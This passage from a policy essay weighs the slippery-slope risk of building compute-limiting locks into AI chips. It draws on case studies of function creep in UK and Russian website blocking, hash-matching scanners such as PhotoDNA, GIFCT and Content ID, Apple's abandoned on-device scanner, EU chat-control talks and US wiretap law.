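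The second and third figures must each assume that the earlier steps have happened. A government that badly wants to redirect the mechanism will try harder than an average one to get past the barriers, so the last figure might be 0.95 instead of 0.8, which would raise the total to 0.61. There may also be more than one route to B. Two independent routes, each with a probability of 0.51, would give a 0.76 probability that at least one leads to B.

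A control is more likely to spread the longer it is in place, even though each added step in a slippery slope argument makes the predicted outcome less likely. If the chance that the control spreads is 5% a year, the chance that it stays within its purpose for ten years is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The chance that it spreads is therefore about 40% over ten years and 64% over twenty. At 1% a year, the ten-year figure is just under 10%. These figures assume that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. In practice, the risk might jump in a war or fall as court rulings accumulate. Even so, a risk that looks negligible to the official who approves a control may be substantial over the life of the system.

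### Comparing with not building

A 40% chance of B is not yet an argument against A, because B might happen anyway. If there were a 30% chance of the same outcome without the mechanism, building it would add only 10 percentage points, and three-quarters of the risk would be there whatever anyone decided. The relevant quantity is

added risk = chance of B with the mechanism − chance of B without it

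Under Volokh's definition of a slippery slope, an earlier decision, A, has to raise the probability of a later one, B. This is the hardest part of the argument to support with history. Volokh notes that confiscation eventually followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia, but says nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. A case in which a control was built and then spread is evidence only of how likely B is after A, not of how likely B would have been without A.

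How much building a control adds to the risk of later restrictions depends on what is being restricted. The US government has already restricted foreign companies' remote access to chips through ordinary regulation, with no lock in the hardware, so there is a considerable chance of more such restrictions even if nobody ever builds a lock. A rule that made chips refuse to run a small model because of its output would be far harder to impose without a mechanism inside the chip, so building that mechanism could create nearly all of the risk of such a rule.

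Besides making B more likely, the mechanism may make it more harmful. A ban that chips enforce by themselves is harder to evade than one that depends on inspectors. Suppose that B would do 100 units of harm with the mechanism and 60 without it. The expected harm is then 0.4 × 100 = 40 with the mechanism and 0.3 × 60 = 18 without it. The mechanism therefore adds 22 units of expected harm, compared with 10 if B did 100 units of harm either way. On these figures, someone should support A only if its own benefits are worth more than 22 units.

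Supporters of chip controls can reply that refusing to build them has drawbacks too. It gives up whatever good A would have done. Volokh calls this "slippery slope inefficiency", where a useful measure fails because enough people fear what might come after it. Refusal may also lead to B, if an angry public or a worried government turns to something more drastic. BIS once suggested exempting chips that can limit training from export controls. If it did, refusing to build such chips could leave foreign customers facing the full controls. If the chance of B were 45% without the mechanism and 40% with it, the slippery slope argument would favour building it.

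The reply is correct, but its force depends on the mechanism's benefits, which are uncertain while tamper-resistant meters and off-switches have no working prototypes. A government also has options besides building the mechanism or refusing to. It could require reporting without an off-switch, or pass a law against other uses first. Volokh thinks that people who strongly oppose an outcome may reasonably start from a presumption against even small steps towards it, provided that they drop the presumption when a step has large benefits or is very unlikely to lead to that outcome. He concedes that others may think this too cautious, because existing obstacles to change may already be enough.

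A government that waits for clear evidence of danger before building an updatable lock into chips may get its training cap too late. Given how long CNAS and Ansari expect secure hardware to take to develop and spread, the cap would arrive five and a half to eight years after that evidence. Waiting looks like a safe compromise because the government can still build the lock later, whereas chips sold with one will stay in use for years.

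## Website blocking lists and how new targets were added

To block websites, an internet provider needs equipment that can stop connections and a list of which connections to stop. Whoever controls the list can add a target without altering the equipment, much as the issuer of chip licences could refuse a new kind of customer. Several countries have blocked websites for more than a decade, so there is a record of what they added and how much the ease of adding entries mattered.

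### How a provider blocks a website

When someone types in a web address (URL) such as www.example.com/page.html, the browser first asks a server, usually the internet provider's, to translate the name www.example.com into a number called an IP address. This lookup service is called the Domain Name System (DNS). The browser then sends its request to that IP address, and the machine there returns the page. The provider can block access at any of these steps.

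In DNS blocking, the provider changes its own records so that the lookup fails or gives a false address. This is cheap, but it blocks everything under the domain name, and users can avoid it by choosing another company's DNS server. In IP blocking, the provider's routers discard traffic to the address of the machine hosting the site, but one machine often hosts many unrelated websites. Clayton's *Failures in a Hybrid Content Blocking System* cites a survey of .com, .net and .org sites in which 87.3% shared an address with at least one other site, and 69.8% with 50 or more. Blocking lawful material along with the target is called overblocking.

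URL blocking is more precise because the provider passes requests through a proxy, a machine that checks the full address and blocks only the listed pages. But if all customers' traffic goes through the proxy, the provider needs a lot of equipment, plus spares in case some of it fails.

BT, one of Britain's largest providers, decided in late 2003 to build something cheaper. Its Cleanfeed system went live in June 2004 to block images of child sexual abuse, using a list of URLs from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that the internet industry had set up in 1996. BT did not publish the design, but Clayton pieced it together from several accounts:

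1. BT looked up the IP address of every site on the list.
2. Its network sent web traffic for those addresses to a proxy and let all other traffic through as usual.
3. The proxy compared a scrambled form of each requested URL with a scrambled copy of the list, much as hash-matching scanners compare files.
4. If the two matched, the customer got a "page unavailable" error. Otherwise the proxy fetched the page.

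The first stage could be crude because the second corrected it, and the second could be small because it handled only suspect traffic. Neither stage looked at any pictures. The proxy knew only that a URL was on the list, so the address of a newspaper or a film site would have worked just as well. (Most websites now encrypt requests, which hides the page address from a proxy of this kind and pushes providers back towards the cruder methods.)

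### From child abuse images to pirated films

BT's decision was only loosely voluntary. *Internet Censorship in the United Kingdom* (McIntyre, 2018) describes how the Home Office pressed providers from 2001 onwards, including by threatening to legislate. The Home Office shelved its plans for legislation in 2009, when a survey found that blocking already covered more than 98% of home connections.

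The IWF's list hardly expanded beyond its original purpose. It held about 500 URLs at a time, and the IWF limited it to indecent images of children. The IWF left out non-photographic images that British law also prohibits, because it feared they would overwhelm the system and weaken public support. The new targets came from companies that wanted their own list.

In 2010 film studios won a copyright case against Newzbin, a members' site that helped people find pirated films. Eleven days after the company went into liquidation, unidentified people opened a nearly identical site called Newzbin2, according to Fieldfisher's *High Court orders ISP to Block Access to Infringing Website*. The new site seemed to operate from abroad, so the studios asked the High Court to make BT block it. They relied on section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, which allows an injunction against a provider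 that knows someone is using its service to infringe copyright.

McIntyre (2011) quotes a film industry representative who said the studios chose BT because it was the largest provider and "already has the technology in place". The court granted the order in July 2011, and the judge referred throughout his reasoning to Cleanfeed, which he described as "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose". BT accepted that the block was feasible, and it had little basis for calling its obligations unclear because it was already doing the same thing for the IWF. BT also argued that the order amounted to general monitoring of its customers, which European law forbids, but the court rejected this too, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

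Under the final order, reproduced in SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011), BT could comply by using Cleanfeed, and the studios could notify BT of further addresses for the same site. The judge applied the order only to services that already included Cleanfeed, either automatically or as an option, so the reach of a child protection system set the scope of a copyright order. BT's lawyer explained, in a passage that Davey posted to a mailing list, that some customers did not want Cleanfeed, such as the police, who wanted no filtering, and banks, which had their own systems.

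BT put the cost of blocking Newzbin2 at about £5,000 initially and £100 for each later notification. The judge had expected the cost to be "modest and proportionate". ISPreview's *Court gives UK ISP BT 14 days to block the Newzbin2 piracy* (2011) quotes his conclusion that BT should pay because it profited from the services that Newzbin2's users relied on.

Newzbin2 extended the system along two of the four dimensions. The system gained new targets, and film studios became new users because they could now supply addresses to block. It collected no new kind of data and imposed no new sanction. Its purpose clearly changed, since watching a pirated film does nothing to defeat a block on child abuse images.

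### Counterfeit watches

Trade marks came next, although Parliament had passed no equivalent of section 97A for them. In 2014 Richemont, the owner of Cartier and Montblanc, asked the High Court to make Britain's five main providers block six websites that sold counterfeit goods. Arnold (2014), who had also heard Newzbin2, held in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* that the court's general authority to grant injunctions gave him the power to order the blocks.

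Arnold reasoned that one more order would cost each provider relatively little, because the providers already had the technology and had bought much of it for other reasons, in particular the IWF list and parental controls. Evidence from the copyright blocks also supported the new ones. Between January 2013 and May 2014, British traffic to the blocked video sites fell by 71%, while traffic from the rest of the world rose by 28%. Some users had moved to other pirate sites, but Arnold concluded that blocking worked reasonably well.

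The judge was less comfortable with where this might lead. Richemont wanted him to consider only the cost of its own application. He refused because the providers were concerned with the total cost of all such orders, and Richemont alone had confirmed about 46,000 infringing websites. He also could not see why it had picked these six websites, the most popular of which ranked below five-millionth in the world. He found the orders proportionate "after some hesitation" and added a sunset clause, under which they would lapse after a set period, provisionally two years, unless the providers agreed to continue or the court renewed them.

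In 2011 he had predicted that there would be no flood of applications, and in 2014 he thought he had been right. According to later commentary collected in vLex's *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corpn v Newzbin Ltd* (2010), British courts had ordered providers to block more than 500 websites. That total was well above one but far below Richemont's 46,000.

The cost of going to court probably explains much of the gap. An unopposed copyright application cost the film studios around £14,000 per website, and monitoring added about £3,600 a year. At £14,000 a site, acting against all 46,000 would cost Richemont about £644 million. Sky, one of the five providers, spent only a mid-three-figure sum to carry out each new order. In 2018, the UK Supreme Court held in *Cartier International AG and others (Respondents) v British Telecommunications Plc and another* that trade mark owners must normally pay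 the providers' blocking costs as well, because the providers had done nothing wrong.

### What the providers reused

People often tell this story as one in which a child protection filter turned into a copyright filter. At BT it did. The providers' evidence in Cartier is more mixed:

| Provider | System for the IWF list | System for copyright orders |
|---|---|---|
| BT | Cleanfeed, from 2004 | Cleanfeed, later together with Nominum |
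| Sky | Mohawk, from 2006 | Hawkeye, developed in 2011 for these orders alone |
| TalkTalk | Detica, from 2006 | A Huawei system first used for parental controls |
| Virgin | Web Blocker, then Web Blocker 2 | Web Blocker 2, after modification |
| EE | A separate system | Procera, supplied by BT |

Only BT and Virgin used the same equipment for both jobs. Sky spent a six-figure sum on a new system, although it already had one that could block individual pages. TalkTalk only ever used its Detica system to block the IWF's list.

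Cleanfeed may therefore have mattered more for what it demonstrated than for what it blocked. Once a large provider had shown that accurate blocking was possible at a modest price, a court could expect the same of others, even if they had to buy equipment. McIntyre similarly calls Cleanfeed a proof of concept, but his claim that function creep was then inevitable is too strong, since Detica was not extended beyond its purpose and Germany repealed its blocking law in 2011.

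### Russia's register

Russia also first justified website blocking as a way to protect children. A July 2012 law created a national register of banned web pages, which providers had to block from 1 November 2012. Officials could add child sexual abuse images, information about making or using drugs, and encouragement of suicide without going to court. The register could also include anything else that a court had found illegal to distribute, so the law's stated purpose did little to limit what could be blocked.

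Later Russian laws added new blocking procedures. From August 2013 they covered pirated films. From February 2014 the Prosecutor General could order blocks, without court approval, on calls for riots, extremism or unauthorised protests. Within weeks, providers had to block the opposition news sites Grani.ru and Kasparov.ru. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the regulator blocked Facebook, Twitter and Instagram.

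All of these were new targets, and the Prosecutor General was a new user. Expansion in the other two dimensions, data and sanctions, required new equipment. A law that came into force in November 2019 required providers to install state-supplied devices that inspect traffic, which gave the authorities new data. In 2021 the regulator used these devices to slow Twitter down without blocking it, which was a new sanction.

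Britain and Russia blocked websites in broadly similar ways, and in both countries adding a site to the list took little technical work. Russian officials could add one on their own, while a British company had to pay lawyers and persuade a judge. This difference in procedure probably explains more about how the lists grew than the technology does, but it is unlikely to be the only cause, because Russia's government was also far keener to silence its critics.

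### Blocks that hit the wrong sites

Overblocking is an error and does not by itself give a blocking system a new purpose. In August 2013, BT and Virgin blocked the website of the Radio Times, a listings magazine, for four days after the Premier League apparently gave them the wrong address. In Russia, a block on a site of cannabis-themed stories also blocked Vladimir Kharitonov's site about electronic publishing, because the two shared an IP address. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2020 that Russia had violated his freedom of expression.

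In Australia, a second agency began using a blocking power for a new purpose and blocked many websites by mistake. Section 313 of the Telecommunications Act 1997 requires providers to give officials reasonable help in enforcing the law, and does not mention websites. The federal police used it to have providers block child abuse sites, and the financial regulator then used it against investment fraud. In April 2013, one of the regulator's requests, aimed at a single IP address, blocked more than 1,200 other websites, including that of the Melbourne Free University. The regulator later admitted that another request had affected about 250,000 sites, nearly all of them without real content. Its staff had not known that websites could share an address. In 2015, a parliamentary committee recommended better guidance and more technical expertise, but did not propose taking the power away.

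Piracy Shield, which the Italian communications regulator AGCOM has run since February 2024, was at first used only for live sport, where there is little time for checking. Providers have 30 minutes to block an address after a rights holder submits it. In October 2024 a mistaken entry cut many Italians off from Google Drive for several hours. A law passed that month extended the duty to block to public DNS services and to virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a customer's traffic through another company's servers. This closed a loophole, since people use both to get round blocks. In 2025 AGCOM opened the system to film premieres and other live programmes. These targets were new, but the 2023 law behind Piracy Shield had already provided for them. In January 2026 AGCOM fined Cloudflare, an American network company, more than €14 million for refusing to apply the blocks on its public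 DNS service.

In December 2024 a Barcelona court authorised LaLiga, Spain's football league, to have internet providers block IP addresses used by pirate streams. Many lawful websites share Cloudflare addresses with those streams, and from February 2025 many users in Spain could not reach these websites during matches. Cloudflare and RootedCON, a group of security professionals, challenged the order, but the court dismissed their case in March 2025. In February 2026 a court in Córdoba ordered two VPN companies to block addresses as well. The Spanish orders only ever targeted football piracy, so function creep did not cause the harm to other websites. British courts have allowed similar blocks for live football since 2017, with criteria for choosing which servers to block. A judge who later considered a request from UEFA, European football's governing body, noted that there was still no evidence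 of overblocking.

Data-centre chips could have a similar problem. If one company owns the chips and rents them to hundreds of customers, refusing a licence because of one customer could stop the work of all the others.

### Cheap extensions and open ones

The cost premise fits new entries of the same kind well. A blocking system handles a pirate site and a counterfeit watch shop the same way, as addresses, and BT could add Newzbin2 for a few thousand pounds. The premise fits less well when an extension needed different equipment, as Russia's did when the authorities wanted to slow a service down. But Sky's new system and Russia's inspection devices show that having to pay for new equipment does not always stop an extension.

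It is also hard to say how much Cleanfeed added to the risk. Section 97A, which implemented a 2001 European directive, dates from 2003, before Cleanfeed went live. A court could have ordered BT to block Newzbin2 even if BT had never built a filter, though the studios would have had a harder time showing that the order was clear, feasible and cheap, and they might have lost.

A defender of these systems can reply that most of the extensions happened publicly. Judges published their reasons and legislatures passed statutes, so this was not function creep in Koops's sense.

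Although the British process was open, most of the orders met little opposition. In 2010 Parliament had passed provisions for a separate system of copyright blocking, but on 3 August 2011, six days after the Newzbin2 judgment, the government announced that it would not bring them into force. After Newzbin2 the providers stopped opposing copyright orders and argued only about the wording, so the judge decided most of them on paper. None of those orders had an end date. The providers did fight the Cartier application, and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, intervened on behalf of people outside the case. The group suggested that blocking orders should last no longer than necessary, and Arnold responded with the sunset clause.

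## Copyright filters and hash-matching scanners

A website blocker blocks addresses, so it misses copies of a banned picture posted elsewhere. A hash-matching scanner looks for the picture itself. It computes a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of prohibited files. The hash is a string of digits that doesn't show whether the original was a photograph of child abuse or a cartoon of a president. The same software can find either, depending on which hashes are on the list.

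A chip that only counts operations doesn't check AI models against a list. If chips instead refused to run any model whose fingerprint was on a list, whoever kept the list could add a competitor's model as easily as a dangerous one.

### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact hash changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the file. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file into 256 bits, and two different files have a negligible chance of giving the same result. Exact hashes therefore produce almost no false matches, but they are easy to evade with a small edit, such as cropping one row of pixels from a picture.

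A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. A simple version works like this:

1. Shrink the picture to 9 pixels by 8 and discard the colour.
2. Compare each pixel with its neighbour on the right, and write 1 if the neighbour is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits.
3. Count the bits in which two hashes differ.
4. Declare a match if the count is no higher than a chosen threshold.

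Saving a photo at lower quality might flip two or three of the 64 bits, while two unrelated photos differ in about half of them. Allowing more bits to differ in a match catches more altered copies but also more innocent files. If the bits of unrelated photos were random, two photos would differ by five bits or fewer about once in 2.2 trillion comparisons, and by ten or fewer about once in 100 million.

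Those odds are for one comparison, but a scanner compares each file with the whole list. With a million entries, an innocent file has about one chance in 2.2 million of matching something at the five-bit threshold, and one in 100 at the ten-bit threshold. Real photos vary less than random bits, since many show a bright sky over dark ground. Working systems therefore use longer hashes and need testing on real pictures.

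Doubling the list of prohibited material that a scanner checks files against roughly doubles the false matches. So if a service adds a second kind of material, everyone whose files it scans faces a higher risk of a false match.

### How many matches are wrong

Suppose a service scans one billion files a day, and one innocent file in a million matches by mistake. The scanner then produces about 1,000 false matches a day. The share of all matches that are false depends on how common the prohibited material is. In both rows below, the scanner finds 90% of it:

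| Prohibited files among the billion | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |

A scanner that works well for one kind of material may work badly for a rarer kind. Reviewers can look at 1,000 files a day and discard the scanner's mistakes, but to do so they must open private files that the owners had a right to keep.

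A wrong entry on the list causes a different kind of error, in which the scanner correctly finds copies of a lawful file. Checking the list carefully reduces this risk. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which also supplies Britain's blocking list, began hashing child abuse images in 2015. According to the IWF's *All-time hash data*, IWF staff look at every image, and a separate team reviews their assessments. Such review is practical for material that nearly everyone can recognise as illegal, but much harder when lawfulness depends on who posted a file and why.

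### PhotoDNA and the terrorism database

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash, in 2009 to find copies of known child abuse images. In 2016 Farid and an American campaign group, the Counter Extremism Project, presented a similar tool for terrorist material. Late that year Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of terrorist hashes.

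The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which the same four companies set up in 2017, now runs the database. Culliford (2021) reports that they created the forum under pressure from American and European governments after attacks in Paris and Brussels. The companies disagreed about what counted as terrorism, so they began with a narrow rule that allowed only material from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list (GIFCT, 2021). Nearly all of it came from groups such as al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Islamic State, and the manifestos of far-right killers did not qualify.

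That rule lasted a little over two years. In 2019, after a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, GIFCT extended the database to footage made by attackers. It added manifestos and propaganda publications after a review in 2021. GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) makes a link to the sanctions list only one of three grounds for inclusion. Material also qualifies if an attacker or accomplice produced it in an attack that set off GIFCT's emergency procedure, or if it fits a category of behaviour.

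By the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items, according to GIFCT (2025). About 91% of the hashes had a behaviour label, and three-quarters of those labels were for "glorification of terrorist acts", a much vaguer category than membership of a listed group. The labels overlap, so the figures don't show how much of the database the original rule would have excluded.

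Most of this growth passes the test for closing a loophole. If the purpose was to keep terrorist propaganda off large platforms, leaving out the Christchurch killer's video defeated it. But the emergency procedure also covers "mass violence", and GIFCT has used it for broadcast attacks on a bank in Kentucky and a high school in Iowa. Removing such videos may be right, but it serves a different purpose unless the attacks were terrorism. The two attacks account for a tiny share of the hashes.

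The database has also gained users. Culliford counted 14 companies with access in July 2021, and by the end of 2024 GIFCT listed 24 companies and services that were using it or preparing to. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that seven more platforms joined the organisation that year, including TikTok and the AI developer Anthropic.

Each GIFCT member decides for itself what to do when content matches a hash in the database, which limits the damage from a bad entry. But few members check one another's entries. By the end of 2024, members other than the one that added the hash had commented on only about 2% of the hashes, nearly always to agree. Outsiders can read GIFCT's rules and statistics but cannot inspect the database.

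The terrorism database was built separately from the lists of child abuse images, which other organisations keep. The technique therefore spread to a new use, while the original system's purpose stayed the same.

Hash matching has also spread to intimate pictures that people share without consent. Facebook began matching reported pictures in 2017 to stop people from reposting them. In 2021 a British charity, SWGfL, launched StopNCII with Facebook's owner, Meta. Someone who fears that such a picture will be posted computes its hash on their own phone and sends only the hash, which participating companies then look for. This means that no stranger has to see the picture first, but also that nobody can check it before its hash goes on the list. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made part of this compulsory by requiring platforms to remove reported pictures within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts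 to find identical copies. Congress debated this extension openly, and few people would want to undo it.

### Content ID and Article 17

YouTube launched Content ID, its copyright filter, in October 2007. American law required it to remove infringing videos when the copyright owner complained, but did not require it to search for them. But the media company Viacom had sued YouTube for $1 billion that March, so YouTube's choice, like BT's, was only loosely voluntary.

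A film studio or record label gives YouTube a reference copy of each work. YouTube computes fingerprints of the sound and picture and compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it applies the policy the owner chose, which may be to block the video, collect its advertising revenue or only track its viewers. In the second half of 2023, owners chose to collect the revenue for more than 90% of claims, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*.

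The European Union came close to requiring this kind of filtering. Under Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive, a large sharing platform is liable for what users upload unless it has made "best efforts" to obtain a licence and to keep out works that the owners have identified to it. It must also remove infringing copies on notice and try to stop them from returning. The European Commission's 2016 draft had mentioned "content recognition technologies". The final text dropped the phrase and ruled out any general duty to monitor, but a platform with YouTube's volume of uploads has no practical way to comply without such technology. As with Cleanfeed in Britain, lawmakers could see from Content ID that a large company was already doing what they wanted others to do.

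Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duties as a threat to free expression. In Poland v Parliament and Council, decided in April 2022, the court agreed that the duties restricted free expression and that the largest platforms would have to filter automatically, but it upheld the duties because of their limits. Platforms may not use a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. Copyright owners must supply the necessary information, and platforms do not have to block a video in advance if finding it unlawful would require their own legal assessment. Users have a right to complain and to have a person review the decision.

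These limits are hard to apply because a fingerprint match shows that a video contains a song, but not whether the video is a parody. Germany's law partly avoids this problem by using criteria that software can measure. Platforms generally have to leave a clip online while any dispute is pending if it uses no more than 15 seconds of a film or song, includes less than half of the original work and combines it with other material. The rule is crude, but it keeps platforms from automatically removing many ordinary quotations when a filter finds a match.

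Article 17 mainly took away platforms' freedom to refuse filters, without extending the filters beyond copyright. That change can matter as much as adding a new target, even though it fits none of the four dimensions.

### Claims made for other reasons

In June 2021, activists were filming a sheriff's sergeant in Oakland, California, when he began playing a Taylor Swift song on his phone. He told them they could record all they liked, but he knew the video couldn't go on YouTube. The video did go on YouTube and stayed there. If Content ID, YouTube's copyright filter, had blocked it, the match would have been correct, but the filter would have helped a police officer avoid scrutiny.

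Others have used Content ID to steal royalties. Starting in 2017, two men in the United States falsely claimed rights to more than 50,000 songs and collected about $23 million. Both pleaded guilty to federal charges.

Google's figures suggest that restricting access prevents much abuse. Anyone can ask YouTube to remove a video through a public web form, and in the second half of 2023 more than 6% of the videos reported this way were the subject of abusive requests. The rate of attempted abuse was ten times higher than in the tools with limited access. About 7,700 partners had access to Content ID, and they made over 99% of all copyright claims. But the royalty fraud went through Content ID, where one dishonest partner can do far more harm than someone using the web form.

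The number of Content ID claims on YouTube has grown quickly. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* reports more than 722 million claims in half of 2021. *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (Van der Sar, 2026) reports a 14% rise in a year.

YouTube uploaders rarely dispute copyright claims. In 2024 they disputed 0.54% of automatic claims and 1.13% of manual ones, and won more than 65% of all disputes, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Even at the lower rate, 2.2 billion claims would lead to about 12 million disputes, and uploaders would win nearly 8 million of them. Uploaders usually win because the claimant withdraws or fails to reply in time, so some of those claims may have been valid. Undisputed claims may also have been wrong, since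 many people don't know their rights or don't think a short video is worth the trouble. The figures don't separate honest mistakes from claims made to silence or exploit someone.

### Apple's scanner on the phone

PhotoDNA and Content ID normally run on a company's own servers, on files that people have sent there. In August 2021 Apple announced a design that would do part of the matching on the customer's phone:

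1. Each iPhone would hold a list of hashes of known child abuse images, encrypted so that the owner could not read it.
2. Before uploading a photo to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, the phone would compute a perceptual hash called NeuralHash. It would attach an encrypted "safety voucher" with the result, which the phone itself could not read either.
3. Apple could decrypt the matching vouchers only when an account had about 30 of them.
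4. Apple would then check the matches with a second hash, and an employee would look at small versions of the photos before reporting anyone.

The threshold of 30 protects well against accidental matches. To choose it, Apple assumed that one innocent photo in a million would match, the same rate as in the worked example. At that rate, a customer with a million photos would have one false match on average. If errors were independent, the chance of 30 false matches would be far below one in a trillion, Apple's stated yearly limit for wrongly flagging an account. Errors may not be independent, since someone might take 30 nearly identical shots, but the employee would probably notice that the photos were harmless.

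In *Bugs in our Pockets*, fourteen security researchers oppose on-device scanning because it can fail and can be evaded or abused (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021). They also reject proponents' claim that it is a security feature. A scanner on a phone could reach notes, messages and family photos that the owner may never have sent to anyone. In Apple's design, only a software rule limited scanning to photos being uploaded to iCloud.

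Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced two unrelated pictures with the same hash. A malicious person could in principle have sent someone 30 harmless pictures designed to match the list. Apple's design included a second, secret hash to catch such tricks.

Apple's main protection against new uses was the way it compiled the list. It would include a hash only if at least two child protection organisations, under different governments, had supplied it. Every iPhone in the world would carry the same list, and Apple would publish its fingerprint so that users and auditors could check this. A single government could not then secretly add a picture of a protest, and if one got in anyway, Apple's reviewers would see that the matches showed no child abuse. Apple also promised to refuse any government request to add other material.

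These safeguards would have made secret misuse much harder. They would have done less against an open legal order, because Apple could have changed the two-organisation rule, the threshold of 30 and the restriction to iCloud uploads in an update. After Newzbin2, a government lawyer could also have readily argued that Apple already had the necessary technology. Apple cancelled the system in December 2022 without deploying it.

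### Scanning private messages in the EU

In May 2022 the European Commission had proposed a broader scheme, under which authorities could order a messaging service to search for child abuse images for up to 24 months and for grooming (adults approaching children for sex) for up to 12, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. The proposal included services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message, so these services would have to scan on the user's device, much as Apple had planned. The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version in 2023, and in October 2025 the Danish government, then chairing the talks among member states, proposed dropping compulsory scanning.

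Meanwhile, companies scanned unencrypted messages voluntarily. Since December 2020, this has required an exemption from EU rules on confidential communications. Lawmakers granted a temporary exemption in 2021 and extended it in 2024. In March 2026, the European Parliament refused another extension by 311 votes to 228, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), and the exemption lapsed on 3 April.

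The exemption was back within four months. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject a new version and 276 voted against rejecting it. According to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026), rejection at that stage of the procedure needed 360 votes. A second attempt to reject it, after Parliament had amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, failed by 286 to 276. The member states accepted the amendments later that month. The expiry date had forced lawmakers to decide again, but the voting rules then favoured reviving the exemption.

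The new exemption runs until 3 April 2028. The preamble to *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) calls for companies to keep false matches to a minimum and publish their error rates every year. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan under the voluntary system, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

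As of 2 December 2026, the EU institutions had not agreed on permanent rules. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes a leaked German cable reporting that at least nine countries wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. Ireland, which was chairing the member states' talks, offered to combine permanent voluntary scanning with search orders against individual users or parts of a service. The German bar association warned that the Irish text removed the explicit protection for encrypted messages, which might allow scanning on users' devices.

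All of these searches concern child sexual abuse, so extending them would keep the same purpose but change the technology. A hash list cannot contain an image that nobody has catalogued or a conversation that has not yet happened. Finding those requires AI software that estimates what a picture or message means. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that more than 600 scientists wrote to the negotiators that nobody can currently build such a system with "error rates below a few percent". At an error rate of 1%, a service that scanned a billion innocent messages a day would raise ten million false alarms a day, compared with 1,000 in the earlier example.

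The scientists also doubted the reliability of PhotoDNA and similar hashes used to detect known images. The Internet Watch Foundation's chief technology officer had earlier dismissed such criticisms as "misconceptions", and its head of policy argued that searching only individual suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse. The negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary exemption will remain in force until April 2028.

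## Wiretap systems built into telephone networks

Police once tapped a telephone by connecting to the copper wires that ran to the suspect's home. Digital exchanges, mobile phones and call forwarding made this harder, so governments began to require phone companies to build an access point into their networks. The access point stays in place between investigations. Lawmakers can expand its use by requiring it in more services, allowing it for more crimes or opening it to more agencies. Intruders can also exploit it.

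### What American carriers had to build

In the United States the requirement comes from the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, known as CALEA. It gave the police no new right to listen. A 1968 law, usually called Title III, already allowed judges to authorise wiretaps for certain crimes, and CALEA made sure that phone companies, or carriers, could carry out such orders. The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the report that accompanied the bill, lists four duties:

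1. Isolate the target's calls from everyone else's so that the government can intercept them.
2. Isolate the numbers at each end of those calls.
3. Supply both in a form that can travel over the government's leased lines to a place away from the carrier's premises.
4. Do this without alerting the target or compromising other people's privacy.

The FBI had shown the committee 183 cases in which technology had hindered lawful surveillance. The largest group, 54 cases, involved mobile networks that could not handle enough taps at once. The FBI's director testified that the bill would give the police neither more nor less access than before. The committee required an employee of the carrier to activate each tap, so that the police could not do it remotely.

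Congress excluded "information services", which store, process or retrieve information for customers over a telecommunications link. The committee's examples included e-mail, online services such as America Online, and internet service providers. Earlier proposals had covered all providers of electronic communications, which the committee said "meant every business and institution in the country". The committee considered such broad coverage impractical and unnecessary for law enforcement, and it did not want to hold back new technology. The police could still get a court order to tap an e-mail provider, but the provider did not have to design its system to make tapping possible.

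One clause let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, extend the law to other companies by treating them as carriers if their services replaced "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and the public interest favoured doing so.

### From telephones to broadband

The FCC first used that clause in 2005, after the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked it to apply the law to broadband and internet telephony. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) did so and gave providers 18 months from November 2005 to comply.

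CALEA's exclusion of information services was an obvious obstacle to covering broadband. The FCC had itself classified cable broadband as purely an information service under the main American communications statute, which defines that term in almost the same words as CALEA. The FCC replied that CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, so the law can cover part of a service and exempt the rest. It would cover carrying a broadband customer's data, but not storing the customer's e-mail, hosting websites or looking up domain names.

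The FCC then had to show that broadband replaced part of the telephone service. In 1994 most people reached the internet by dialling in over a phone line, and broadband had since replaced dial-up. Internet telephony replaced ordinary calls, and the FCC covered any such service that let users both call ordinary phone numbers and receive calls from them. It argued that this was in the public interest because equal treatment would not distort competition, and because criminals would otherwise move to services the police could not tap.

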